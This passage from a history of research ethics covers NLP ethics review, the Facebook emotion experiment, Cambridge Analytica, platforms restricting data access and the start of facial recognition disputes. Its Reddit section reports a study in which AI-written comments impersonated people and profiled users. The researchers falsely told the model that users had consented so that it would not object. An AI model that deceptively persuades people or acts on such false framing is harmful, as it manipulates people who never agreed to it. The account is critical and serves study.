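The chairs fill in the table themselves and have left many rows blank, so it can't show a reliable trend. Rejections are clearly rare, though, and the ten in 2025 are the most on record. The zeros for 2026 are uncertain because that year's chair was not entirely sure about the conditional acceptances and met the program chairs only after authors had received their decisions.

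Other ethics measures developed around these reviews. ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for the 2021 conference reserved the right to reject papers for breaching the code. In late 2021, the ACL's executive appointed a permanent ethics committee, which surveyed members early the next year. *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing* (Benotti, Fort and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of the respondents wanted more resources and discussion forums, and 36 percent wanted training materials.

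From 2022, authors also had to complete a checklist. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* explains that earlier chairs had found ethics flagging inconsistent and too late in the process. Reviewers for ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that several of the conferences share, now flag papers under its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*. They must justify each flag, and the guidelines warn that too many flags can hold up valuable research. The long-term goal in ACL's *ethical review recommendations* is for ordinary reviewers to treat ethics as part of their job.

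Ethics review has been in place for more than five years. NAACL's account of its origins lists the World Medical Association's declarations, the ACM code, the French events, Hovy and Spruit's article and the ACL workshops, but no scandals.

### How often researchers sought formal approval

Before these rules, NLP researchers rarely sought approval from an institutional review board (IRB). For *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021), Santy, Rani and Choudhury searched the ACL archive for terms such as "ethics committee" and "IRB", then read the 210 papers they found up to 2019. About 94 percent of these had obtained approval. Fewer than 0.8 percent of all NLP papers since 2006 had sought it, and fewer than 1.3 percent of those since 2016. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, about 35 percent of papers mentioned such reviews, though most papers there include a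 user study.

They examined 58 of the papers, excluding those from workshops. Most had sought approval to collect data (24 papers) or to have people label it (20). Only seven had sought it for scraping data from the web, one for reusing existing data and one for a whole system. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021) noted that laws and institutions differ between countries and that some boards lack the expertise to judge legal compliance. It therefore proposed that the ACL set minimum expectations for everyone.

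Santy and colleagues hoped that somebody would repeat the count after a few years, but the later figures measure something else. The share of long papers with a section on ethics or social impact rose from 15.7 percent at the ACL's 2021 conference to 23.3 percent a year later. Writing such a section takes much less effort than going to a review board, and Bender (2024) still complained that people often skip IRB review.

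Approvals began to grow steadily in 2016, a little late for a reaction to the Snowden disclosures of 2013. But this is weak evidence either way, because review boards protect the people researchers study. A program that reads intercepted email could easily pass review if its developers had trained it on text from consenting volunteers.

### How much Snowden contributed

Snowden's direct influence on NLP ethics was small. It is plain in Strube's teaching, and some of it reached Hovy and Spruit through Rogaway. Documents can understate an influence, and two years of news about surveillance may have made researchers more willing to discuss ethics. But criticism of Mechanical Turk began three years before the disclosures and had a clearer result. By 2021, Bender and Fort were calling fair pay for crowd workers a "fairly settled" requirement, citing Fort's 2011 article. Fort was an ethics chair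 in 2020, 2021 and 2025, so one of the people who raised the complaint also helped apply the rules. A small group of insiders changed this norm through persistence, without a public scandal.

One likely reason for the difference from cryptography is that the Snowden documents never forced NLP researchers to answer for their own work. They exposed the agencies' conduct, and NIST had to answer for a specific algorithm in a standard. In the hacker camp talk *Mass Surveillance abusing Computational Linguistics and Human Language Technology*, vecirex (2017) observed that the public still knew little about how agencies' surveillance of communications worked. Without a named paper or program to point to, it was hard to demand that the ACL withdraw or condemn something.

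If Snowden's disclosures had really changed the norms of NLP research, researchers would probably have lost the most in defence funding. Hovy and Spruit left the decision about whether to accept such funding to the individual researcher. Five years later, Bender and Fort saw good practice emerging on four specific issues: pay, scraped data, the treatment of identity and the energy that experiments use.

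## From the Facebook emotion experiment to Cambridge Analytica

Social computing, the study of how people behave and interact through online systems, had two scandals in four years. The first, in June 2014, was over an experiment on Facebook users by a Facebook data scientist and two researchers from Cornell University. The second, in March 2018, was over Facebook profiles that a psychologist at the University of Cambridge had collected for a political consultancy. A 2015 survey of the field gives some idea of what researchers believed between the two scandals.

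### An experiment on 689,003 people

Facebook uses a ranking program to choose which friends' posts appear in each person's news feed, and it constantly tests changes to the program. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported one such test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The test ran for a week in January 2012 on 689,003 people who used the site in English, to find out whether emotions spread between people who have no direct contact.

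Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list, so no researcher read the posts. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out each time the user viewed the feed, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Two control groups lost a matching share of posts at random. Because 46.8 percent of posts contained a positive word, the controls for users who lost a tenth of the positive posts lost 4.68 percent of all posts.

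People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand words they wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. Psychologists often measure such differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Here, d ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. If word usage follows a bell curve, a d of 0.02 means that a random person from the control group would use more positive words than a random person from the experimental group about 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

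It's also debatable whether the study measured emotions, because people may simply copy the tone of what they read. Kramer and colleagues replied that imitation can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. But those crossover effects were the weakest in the study.

The outcry was mainly about consent. The paper said the experiment was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, which all users accept when they open an account, and that this constituted informed consent. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment?* called the experiment unethical research on human subjects and said it was not very good research.

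Cornell's review board considered the project only after Facebook had finished the experiment. As *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* recounts, the board decided it didn't need to review the project because Hancock had seen only the results. But the experiment's paper credits all three authors with designing the research, which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer still agreed with Cornell that federal policy required no review, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*. Facebook took no federal research money, so the Common Rule didn't bind it.

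In July 2014 the editor of PNAS, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish the paper in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. PNAS required its authors to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook had no obligation to follow it when it collected the data, and the rule did not stop academics from using data collected that way. The paper stayed in print, but Verma considered it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

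Defenders of the experiment had two reasonable arguments. The weaker was that such a tiny effect could hardly have hurt anyone. The paper itself argued that even a d of 0.001 mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. If the total effect is large enough to matter for public health, as the paper suggested, then so is the possible harm. The stronger argument came from the bioethicist Eric Meslin, quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, who warned that virtually every social platform was probably running similar tests and that attacking Facebook could drive the research underground. The public knew about this test only because Facebook had let its employee publish it.

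### What researchers believed in 2015

Internet researchers had argued about consent long before 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* lists guidelines from 1999, 2002, 2004 and 2012. In 2008 a group released a dataset of students' Facebook profiles, and outsiders identified the university and some of the students within days. Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab, in *Beyond the Belmont Principles* (2016), called the emotion experiment a catalyst for public discussion that amplified a conversation already a decade old.

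Their survey ran for four weeks in April and May 2015, less than a year after the outcry. They wrote to about 2,800 people, mostly authors at conferences where research with online data is common, and also advertised on mailing lists. They received 263 usable responses, 100 of them from people with degrees in computer science or engineering. The survey asked about 30 attitudes and practices, and respondents supported some principles strongly:

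| Researchers should ... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| remove people from a dataset if they ask | 91.5% |
| think about unusual cases when designing a study | 88.6% |
| ask colleagues about their ethics practices | 87.1% |
| ask a review board for advice | 73.3% |
| share results with the people they studied | 69.2% |
| tell people why they are collecting data | 66% |
| collect data only when the benefits outweigh the potential harms | 56.9% |

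Only 22 percent of respondents thought that collecting online data always required informed consent, the principle at the centre of the 2014 dispute over the Facebook experiment. The share was 65 percent for potentially sensitive information and 52 percent for personal information, but only 44 percent for data from minors. About 36 percent had never used online data without consent, while about 35 percent did so often or very often.

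Respondents also disagreed about deceiving participants, ignoring a website's terms of service, or removing unusual individuals from a dataset before sharing it, and about whether informed consent was possible in a very large study. They agreed on some duties, but there was no practice that nearly all of them rejected. On average they opposed breaking terms of service, for example, but their answers varied widely.

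Many researchers already practiced some of these duties. Of the respondents, 58 percent had discussed ethics with a review board at least once, 64 percent had shared results with participants at least a few times, and half had made datasets available to other academics or to the public. Answers hardly differed between fields except on deception, although many researchers interviewed beforehand had blamed the disagreements on discipline, and especially on computer scientists. One of the few patterns Vitak and colleagues found was that the more often respondents gathered data through third-party applications, the less they agreed with the principles in the table and similar ones. Cambridge Analytica's data came from an application of that kind.

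Like Fort and Couillault's surveys of language-processing researchers that year, this survey relied on volunteers, who may have wanted to look good, and had no earlier survey to compare with. The results therefore can't show how much the emotion experiment had changed anyone's mind, but they do show that respondents still disagreed about consent after a year of bad publicity.

### How the profiles were collected

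Cambridge Analytica's methods began with published research. From 2013, researchers in Cambridge showed that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook can predict scores on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Noah Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2019, gives the fullest official account of what happened next. In early 2014, representatives of SCL, Cambridge Analytica's British parent group, approached academics in Cambridge, including the psychology lecturer Aleksandr Kogan, about turning the research into a product for political campaigns.

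SCL needed Kogan's app because it could still collect data about its users' friends. Facebook's application programming interface (API), which outside programs use to collect its data, let an app take information from the profiles of a user's friends as well as the user's own. The friends didn't have to do anything or know about it. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it was ending this access, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan had made his app for his university laboratory in 2013, so it qualified for the extra year.

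He set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), in May 2014 and signed a contract with SCL in June. The app got a new name and new terms, which no longer mentioned academic use or the university. The process then worked like this:

1. Qualtrics, a survey company, recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars each and asked them to log in to Facebook through the app.
2. The app took each person's Facebook ID, gender, birth date, town, friends list and likes. It took much the same from the friends, along with their names, if their privacy settings let the survey-taker see those details.
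3. Kogan used the survey-takers, whose answers and likes he had, to train a program that predicted personality from likes alone.
4. He ran the program on the friends, who had answered nothing. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten pages.
5. GSR matched the scores with voter records that SCL supplied, and sent the results back.

About half of the survey-takers at first refused to give the app access to their Facebook accounts. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected users' Facebook IDs, which lead to their profiles, so even the people who agreed did so based on a false promise.

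According to Phillips, the app took data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends, roughly 200 friends per user. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* reported that Facebook's own estimate was up to 87 million people.

Press reports usually describe the app as a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), prepared for a British parliamentary committee, Kogan says that the quiz was a later version, that only a few hundred people used it, and that its data did not go to SCL. He also says that SCL never received the raw data, only personality scores, demographic details and likes for about 500 selected pages. However, Phillips found that in 2015 GSR handed over the data Kogan had used to train the program.

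Kogan gave more data to a company owned by Christopher Wylie, who had represented SCL in the early negotiations and took the story to the newspapers in 2018. By Kogan's account, Wylie's company received all the American likes, and GSR later told it to delete them. Like the Tuskegee whistleblower, Wylie was an insider, but he had also helped to set up the project.

The press had already reported it once, in several stories in December 2015. Facebook then demanded that Kogan and SCL delete the data. Both certified that they had, but copies survived. Bill Cooke, a management professor at the University of York, asked Cambridge to investigate, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’*. Very little else happened for more than two years. By March 2018 there was a named witness, and Donald Trump, whose campaign had hired Cambridge Analytica,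 was president.

### What Cambridge had decided

In 2015 Kogan asked the University of Cambridge for permission to use GSR's data in academic research. The psychology ethics committee refused. He appealed, and the University Ethics Committee upheld the refusal because most of the data came from users' friends who had not consented. This account comes from *Don't blame Cambridge for Facebook's privacy crisis*, a post by a member of that committee on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. According to the University of Cambridge (2018), Kogan was applying again when Facebook asked for the data to be deleted, so he withdrew the application.

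The committee's decision came three years before the scandal and rested on the very objection that later dominated the news. It was also stricter than Cornell's in 2014. Cornell's board faced data that a company had gathered without meaningful consent and concluded that the matter was outside its remit. Cambridge's committees faced something similar and said no. (Kogan wanted the data itself, while Hancock had seen only results, so the two requests weren't identical.)

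But the refusal didn't protect the people affected, because GSR had begun delivering data to SCL in late 2014 and the committees had no authority over a private company. The university let its academics run businesses if they did so in a personal capacity and had no conflicts of interest. These conditions concern the academic's loyalties rather than the people whose data the business collects. Cambridge may also have been inconsistent, since Kogan says it had approved his earlier laboratory research, in which the same app collected data about participants' friends.

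In both scandals, data collection fell outside a review board's authority because a company was involved. Facebook collected the data in the 2014 scandal, and the data in the 2018 scandal was collected by a company that a university lecturer had founded for the purpose.

### What regulators found

Regulators imposed penalties that ethics committees could not. The FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users, but the bankrupt firm never answered the complaint, so the FTC made its finding without a contested hearing. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, settled with the FTC and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In a related case, Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for misleading users about their control over their privacy.

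In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had been investigating the political use of personal data since 2017. It fined Facebook £500,000 and prosecuted SCL for ignoring an enforcement notice, for which a court fined SCL £18,000. Nix was banned from being a company director for seven years. The ICO's final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) describes Facebook data stored in personal Gmail accounts and on servers with little thought for security.

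The same letter cast doubt on some of the larger claims about the firm. After reviewing 700 terabytes of material, the ICO concluded that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. It found that they had mostly used off-the-shelf analytical tools, and that some of their own staff worried about the leadership's public claims about its influence. The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims* reported that this may have been an exaggeration. The ICO cited one estimate of 130 billion data points in total, which would average fewer than 600 per person.

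The personality scores were also poor. Kogan estimated that they were right on all five traits for about 1 percent of people and wrong on all five for about 6 percent. They were more accurate than random guesses but less accurate than assuming everyone was average. He also argued that Facebook's ordinary advertising tools would have targeted people better, and said the work was worth "literally nothing" for that purpose, according to Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament*. Kogan had an obvious interest in playing down the harm, but the ICO's findings are consistent with his account.

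There is no good evidence that Cambridge Analytica's profiles swayed an election, and there is some reason to doubt that they could have. They may still have changed some votes, because the ICO examined how the firm handled data and nobody ran a controlled test of its messages on voters. Much of the scandal's force came from a claim in the firm's own sales pitch. It is still fair to hold researchers responsible for taking tens of millions of people's data without their consent, which regulators did establish.

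### Which responses came first

Zunger's article on computing's ethics crisis, published five days after the March 2018 reports, also proposed a remedy that combined features of review boards, the certification of professional engineers, and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. He argued that if breaking an ethics code could end a career, employers couldn't easily replace an engineer who refused to do something harmful, because the replacement would face the same risk.

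Licensing makes sense for engineers in companies, but it fits this case badly. Kogan was a psychologist, and psychology is one of the fields that Zunger praised for its strong review boards. The boards did their job, but it made no difference. A licence might have restrained the engineers who built Facebook's API, which Zunger says alarmed many of their peers when it launched in 2010. No licensing for computer scientists followed.

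The internet researchers' guidelines may be a better example of a response to scandal. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international society, released *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* after its 2019 conference. DATALAB, the Danish research centre of co-chair Anja Bechmann, presented them as especially important at a time of distrust caused partly by the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

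The work had begun much earlier, though. In 2017 another co-chair, Charles Ess, told AoIR's mailing list that the association had started a working group at its Berlin conference the previous October. One main reason was that, for the first time, most of the people at the ethics panels had come from outside the United States. The other was that new research, especially with "big data", had raised questions that the 2002 and 2012 guidelines only partly covered. The group already included a research manager from Facebook. Ess planned to discuss drafts at the 2018 conference and put a final version to a vote at the 2019 conference or soon afterwards.

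The association kept to that timetable. In *IRE 3.0 guidelines now available*, franzke, Ess and colleagues called the release the result of a three-year process. So the scandal didn't start the guidelines or noticeably speed them up. It could have affected what the group wrote after March 2018, but the new elements that AoIR itself highlighted, attention to the whole life of a research project and to the safety of researchers, aren't obvious responses to Cambridge Analytica. The scandal mostly made people more receptive to the guidelines.

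AoIR's ethics guidelines have lasted. Its *Ethics* page still listed the 2019 version as the latest in June 2026, and the association has kept an ethics committee. But the page offers the guidelines as a starting point for reflection, and the association does not penalize researchers who ignore them. Deliberation in computing typically produces unenforced guidance like this, as it did with the Menlo Report before security conferences took it up.

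There is little evidence of change at the universities. Cambridge began a review of the case in March 2018, having relied until then on Kogan's assurances that his company had used no university resources or academic data. Critics told Times Higher Education that the university's response was inadequate. The ICO later audited the university's Psychometrics Centre and recommended significant changes in how it handled data, although the centre's *Statement on politics* says that Kogan never worked there and that none of its apps ever took profile information from users' friends. Neither the review nor the audit amounted to a rule for academics who collect data through their own companies, and Kogan had used the lack of such a rule.

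Facebook had closed the other gap, access to friends' profiles, by the spring of 2015, well before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The scandal led platforms to restrict data access much more broadly, which affected researchers who had no involvement in political campaigns.

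## Research on social media after platforms restricted their data

The Cambridge Analytica scandal changed what social media researchers could do more than it changed their beliefs about what was right, and the companies that held the data made most of the changes. Until 2018, researchers who couldn't program could study Facebook with Netvizz, a free app by Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam that used Facebook's API to download posts and comments as spreadsheets. *Digital methods in a post-API environment* (Perriam, Birkbak and Freeman, 2019) reports that Netvizz reached 60,000 users. By August 2019, the public could no longer use it.

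### What the companies closed

Some of the restrictions began before the scandal broke in March 2018. The dates below come from Perriam and colleagues and from *After the 'APIcalypse'*, a 2019 article by the media scholar Axel Bruns.

| Date | Change | Planned before the scandal? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Instagram, which Facebook owns, limits its API to marketing and advertising tools | Yes, already in force |
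| 5 February 2018 | Facebook stops apps from connecting a comment on a page with the same user's activity elsewhere | Yes, announced in 2017 |
| 4 April 2018 | Instagram shuts its old public API | Yes, but for 31 July |
| 4 April 2018 | Facebook cuts access to data on events, groups and pages | No known plan |
| July 2018 | Twitter makes developers explain in detail how they will use its data | No known plan |

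The April cuts hurt researchers most. Researchers at Aalborg University's TANTlab in Copenhagen had used anonymised data on Facebook events to find out, for example, whether people who go to events at public libraries also go to classical concerts. The cuts made that work virtually impossible. The February deadline instead led the lab to collect more data than one of its studies needed. Two of its researchers were collecting posts about the HPV vaccine when they learned of the deadline, and the lab responded by gathering a large dataset on public Facebook pages across Denmark while it still could.

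Facebook made existing apps apply for approval again. Netvizz failed this review, and Facebook didn't explain why. Twitter's terms restricted research on subjects such as political beliefs, race and religion. Twitter also refused to renew the academic contract of Texifter, which ran the only commercial data service specifically for scholars. Texifter closed the service in September 2018.

### Protecting users or escaping scrutiny

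Bruns argues that the companies used the scandal to escape scrutiny. Facebook's first statement blamed Kogan, the Cambridge psychologist who had collected the profiles, drawing attention away from its own business of selling targeted advertising. A determined abuser could still buy data from a reseller or copy it from the website, but the restrictions stopped university researchers who were studying hate speech and disinformation. Facebook also acted against data collection that didn't use its API. In early 2019 it changed the code of its web pages to block a browser plugin from the news organisation ProPublica that recorded the political advertisements volunteers saw.

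Bruns had a stake in access to platform data, because his own project had followed the public activity of all 3.7 million Australian Twitter accounts. He concedes that the damage to research could have come "by accident or design".

Facebook said it acted against the ProPublica plugin "to keep people's information safe". It justified closing the APIs by citing Kogan, who it said had obtained the data legitimately and broken the rules only by passing it on. Open access has this weakness because a company can't control data once someone else has a copy, as Facebook found when it told Kogan to delete his.

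Some researchers thought their colleagues deserved part of the blame. *Some Provocations to Social Media Researchers after the Cambridge Analytica Moment* (Bruns, 2019) summarises a keynote in which Rebekah Tromble told an audience of internet researchers to get over themselves. The companies had built APIs for app developers, businesses and the media, and academic research did nothing for their profits. Tromble also called Cambridge Analytica an academic scandal. She said many researchers gathered as much data as they could without starting from a question, and gave too little attention to protecting it. She rejected the excuse that the posts were public, since users rarely understand who will read them and why. But in *Where Have All the Data Gone?* (2021), she wrote that the closures had significantly undermined several lines of research.

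The best evidence for Bruns's suspicion predates the scandal. Instagram's 2016 rules gave access to marketers but not to non-profit research, which is hard to explain as a way to protect privacy. Well before April 2018, Facebook had also closed the route through friends' profiles that Kogan had used. But the commercial motive already existed in 2016, so the scandal did not create it. The scandal brought Instagram's shutdown forward by almost four months and gave Facebook a respectable reason for closures that it might otherwise have had to defend. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this was deliberate.

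### Social Science One

Facebook offered researchers a partial replacement in April 2018. Gary King of Harvard and Nate Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One, with support from seven American foundations, to choose research projects on social media and democracy. King and Persily reasoned that fully independent scholars get too little data to find out much, while those who work inside the company get the data but may need its permission to publish. Social Science One would act as a trusted third party that knew the company's secrets, leaving the researchers free to publish.

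An application had to pass three stages:

1. The Social Science Research Council, a non-profit body, organised peer review.
2. A separate panel reviewed ethics and privacy.
3. The co-chairs of Social Science One made the final decision, partly on the basis of confidential information such as pending lawsuits.

Bruns objected most to the third stage, which let the co-chairs reject a project that had passed the other two, for reasons they couldn't disclose and with no right of appeal. The first call for proposals also ruled out research into Facebook's internal policies, decisions and product development, and any work for journalism or advocacy. King and Persily had advised choosing questions that were either useful to the company or "orthogonal to company interests", and a study of whether Facebook's own design spreads disinformation fits neither description.

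Researchers also doubted that a scheme like this could be big enough. Twitter had chosen six of 1,300 applications for a similar programme in 2013, and two of more than 230 in 2018. In the open letter *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, Bruns (2018) and more than 20 colleagues asked instead for a research API open to any university researcher whose ethics board had approved the work. They also wanted permission to share data through secure archives, so that others could check their results. The signatories included the co-chairs of the group that was then writing the Association of Internet Researchers' new ethics guidelines.

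King and Persily replied that few companies would help with research designed only to evaluate their own actions. That is probably true, but it's a better argument for making access compulsory than for Social Science One.

### Breaking the terms of service

Without the APIs, researchers could ask users to donate their data, buy data from commercial services, or take it without permission. The Danish project Digital Footprints had already tried donation by inviting Facebook users to connect their accounts to its app. Commercial services were usually too expensive for academics and offered the simple statistics that market researchers want. The third option was scraping, which means using a program to copy what a website displays.

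Scraping breaks most platforms' terms of service. On Facebook it also requires a fake account, and the ranking algorithm determines what that account sees. The company can change its pages at any time to block scrapers. Bruns also raised the ethical concern that a fake account may have to interact with real people and so deceive them. Perriam and colleagues doubted that some review boards would approve scraping at all, and noted that a computer scientist in Denmark and a sociologist in Britain may face quite different standards.

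Researchers became more willing to break terms of service, although respondents to Vitak and colleagues' 2015 survey had, on average, opposed doing so. The best evidence for this change comes from the interviews in *Research ethics practices in a changing social media landscape* (Kinder-Kurlanda and Weller, 2020). Kinder-Kurlanda and Weller interviewed more than 40 researchers, starting in 2013, and began re-interviewing them at the end of 2019. They asked each researcher to read the earlier transcript during a break and say what had changed.

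In the first round of interviews, researchers worried mostly about privacy and whether they could quote a post. Those who ignored an API's terms did so for convenience or because they knew no better. By the second round, interviewees had firmer habits for protecting users in publications, but many also felt an ethical obligation to question the platforms' control over data, even if that meant breaking legal rules. These were early results without counts, so it is unclear how common the new attitude was. After the scandal over misused data, researchers became more careful with users' information. They also became less respectful of the companies' rules, mainly in reaction to what the companies had done.

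### Compulsory access in Europe

Platforms continued to reduce the access they gave researchers voluntarily. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). These closures came five and six years after the scandal, too late to count as a direct response to it.

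The European Union meanwhile made it a legal duty for large platforms to give researchers data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. A platform that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk on how this access works by Katrin Weller, one of the two researchers behind the repeat interviews.

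For publicly visible data, under Article 40(12), each company runs its own application process, and some respond poorly. Access to non-public data, under Article 40(4), goes through government regulators:

1. A researcher at an academic institution, free of commercial interests, writes a separate application for each platform. The project must concern a systemic risk to the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, and need data that isn't available elsewhere. The researcher must also meet strict security standards.
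2. The regulator in the researcher's own country helps to develop and check the application.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, makes the decision, often after several rounds of questions.

Kogan would have failed the first step of an Article 40 application because he had a company and a paying client. Weller said in September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any requests for non-public data. Many Article 40 applications had failed or were still under review.

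During the drafting of the detailed rules, the platforms objected that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Weller retorted that the same companies regularly sell such data. What the law covers is also open to dispute. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Act never defines "data", which lets companies offer narrow, ready-made sets of anonymous statistics.

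The EU is enforcing its rules on researchers' access to data, but slowly. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan from X (formerly Twitter) to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). In August the Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms.

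### AI-written comments on Reddit

In 2019, Bruns expected researchers to turn to Reddit, among other places, because its public data was still easy to get. Reddit consists of discussion forums moderated by volunteers. One of these, r/ChangeMyView, is unusually attractive for research on persuasion because people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

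From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in more than 1,000 discussions on a Reddit forum without telling anyone, according to the University of Lausanne. The 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

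The researchers had one AI model guess a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, to make the replies more persuasive. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to the model. The researchers falsely told it that the users had given informed consent, and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Whoever wrote that presumably expected the model to object, so the team almost certainly knew about the consent norm.

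In April 2024 the university's ethics committee called the planned study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so following the advice would have stopped the study as designed, but the advice wasn't binding. The lead researcher left the university that September and started the study afterwards, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval for switching to personal profiling.

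When the researchers finally told the forum's moderators about the experiment, the moderators complained to the university. According to the moderators' account, described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but would not block publication, because the findings were important and the risks "minimal". On 26 April 2025 the moderators told the forum's members. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands, and the company banned the accounts. Within days the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. As at Tuskegee, where far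 more was at stake, publicity quickly succeeded after an internal complaint had failed. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments.

It is still unclear who was responsible. The university said that none of its researchers or students were working on the project when it took place, which is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. The researchers have stayed anonymous, so any harm to their reputations has been small.

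The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Many social media researchers had come to accept a similar argument for scraping, but a platform's terms mostly protect the company, while the forum's ban on AI comments protected the people in the experiment. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and had done so before. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the problem went beyond deception, because the researchers had wilfully broken the rules on which a community built its trust.

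Consent norms had therefore taken hold among the people who judged the experiment, but they didn't prevent it. The response was harsher than in 2014, when the journal kept the Facebook emotion study in print. But critics in 2025 had much more to object to, including the false identities and the profiling, so the harsher response doesn't show that researchers had come to think consent is always necessary. The scandal also gave platforms a new argument for restricting research. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias warned that companies had used earlier scandals to justify such restrictions while continuing to experiment on their own users.

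Researchers have since tested AI persuasion with participants' consent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers warned participants beforehand that they might see persuasive information. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) agreed to take part but were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. As the Zurich team argued, people who know they are in a study may behave differently, but these designs still conceal much of the experiment while letting people refuse.

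Consent from individuals doesn't settle what researchers owe a forum as a whole. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the Zurich team's comments, suggests that future guidelines may need to require researchers to consult communities and disclose AI authorship, and to ban impersonation. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study that found that only 13.9 percent of the Reddit papers it examined mentioned ethics review. The article also describes a team that retracted its paper after the community it had studied complained, even though the team reported having ethical approval.

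## The controversies over facial recognition research, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers, journalists, civil liberties groups and an artist raised separate complaints about work on faces. Critics of the Zurich experiment, by contrast, objected to a single study by one team. The facial recognition critics disagreed about the remedy, with some wanting more accurate programs and others wanting certain kinds of research to stop.

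Facial recognition had alarmed the public before 2018. In January 2001 a company called Viisage and its partners scanned about 70,000 people entering the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, without telling them. The system picked out 19 people who supposedly had outstanding warrants, all of them petty criminals, and the police arrested none of them. The scan caused a backlash, but this doesn't seem to have slowed the field down, and after the attacks of 11 September the US government began to invest heavily in face recognition. Turk (2020), in *Is FG Enabling a Surveillance Dystopia?*, reminded a conference of face researchers of the Tampa scan. Matthew Turk had helped to invent eigenfaces, the method Viisage's system used.

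### An audit of three companies

Joy Buolamwini began the best-known study of these years in 2016 as a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), after having trouble with face detection systems, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. At the time, Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies whose programs they tested.

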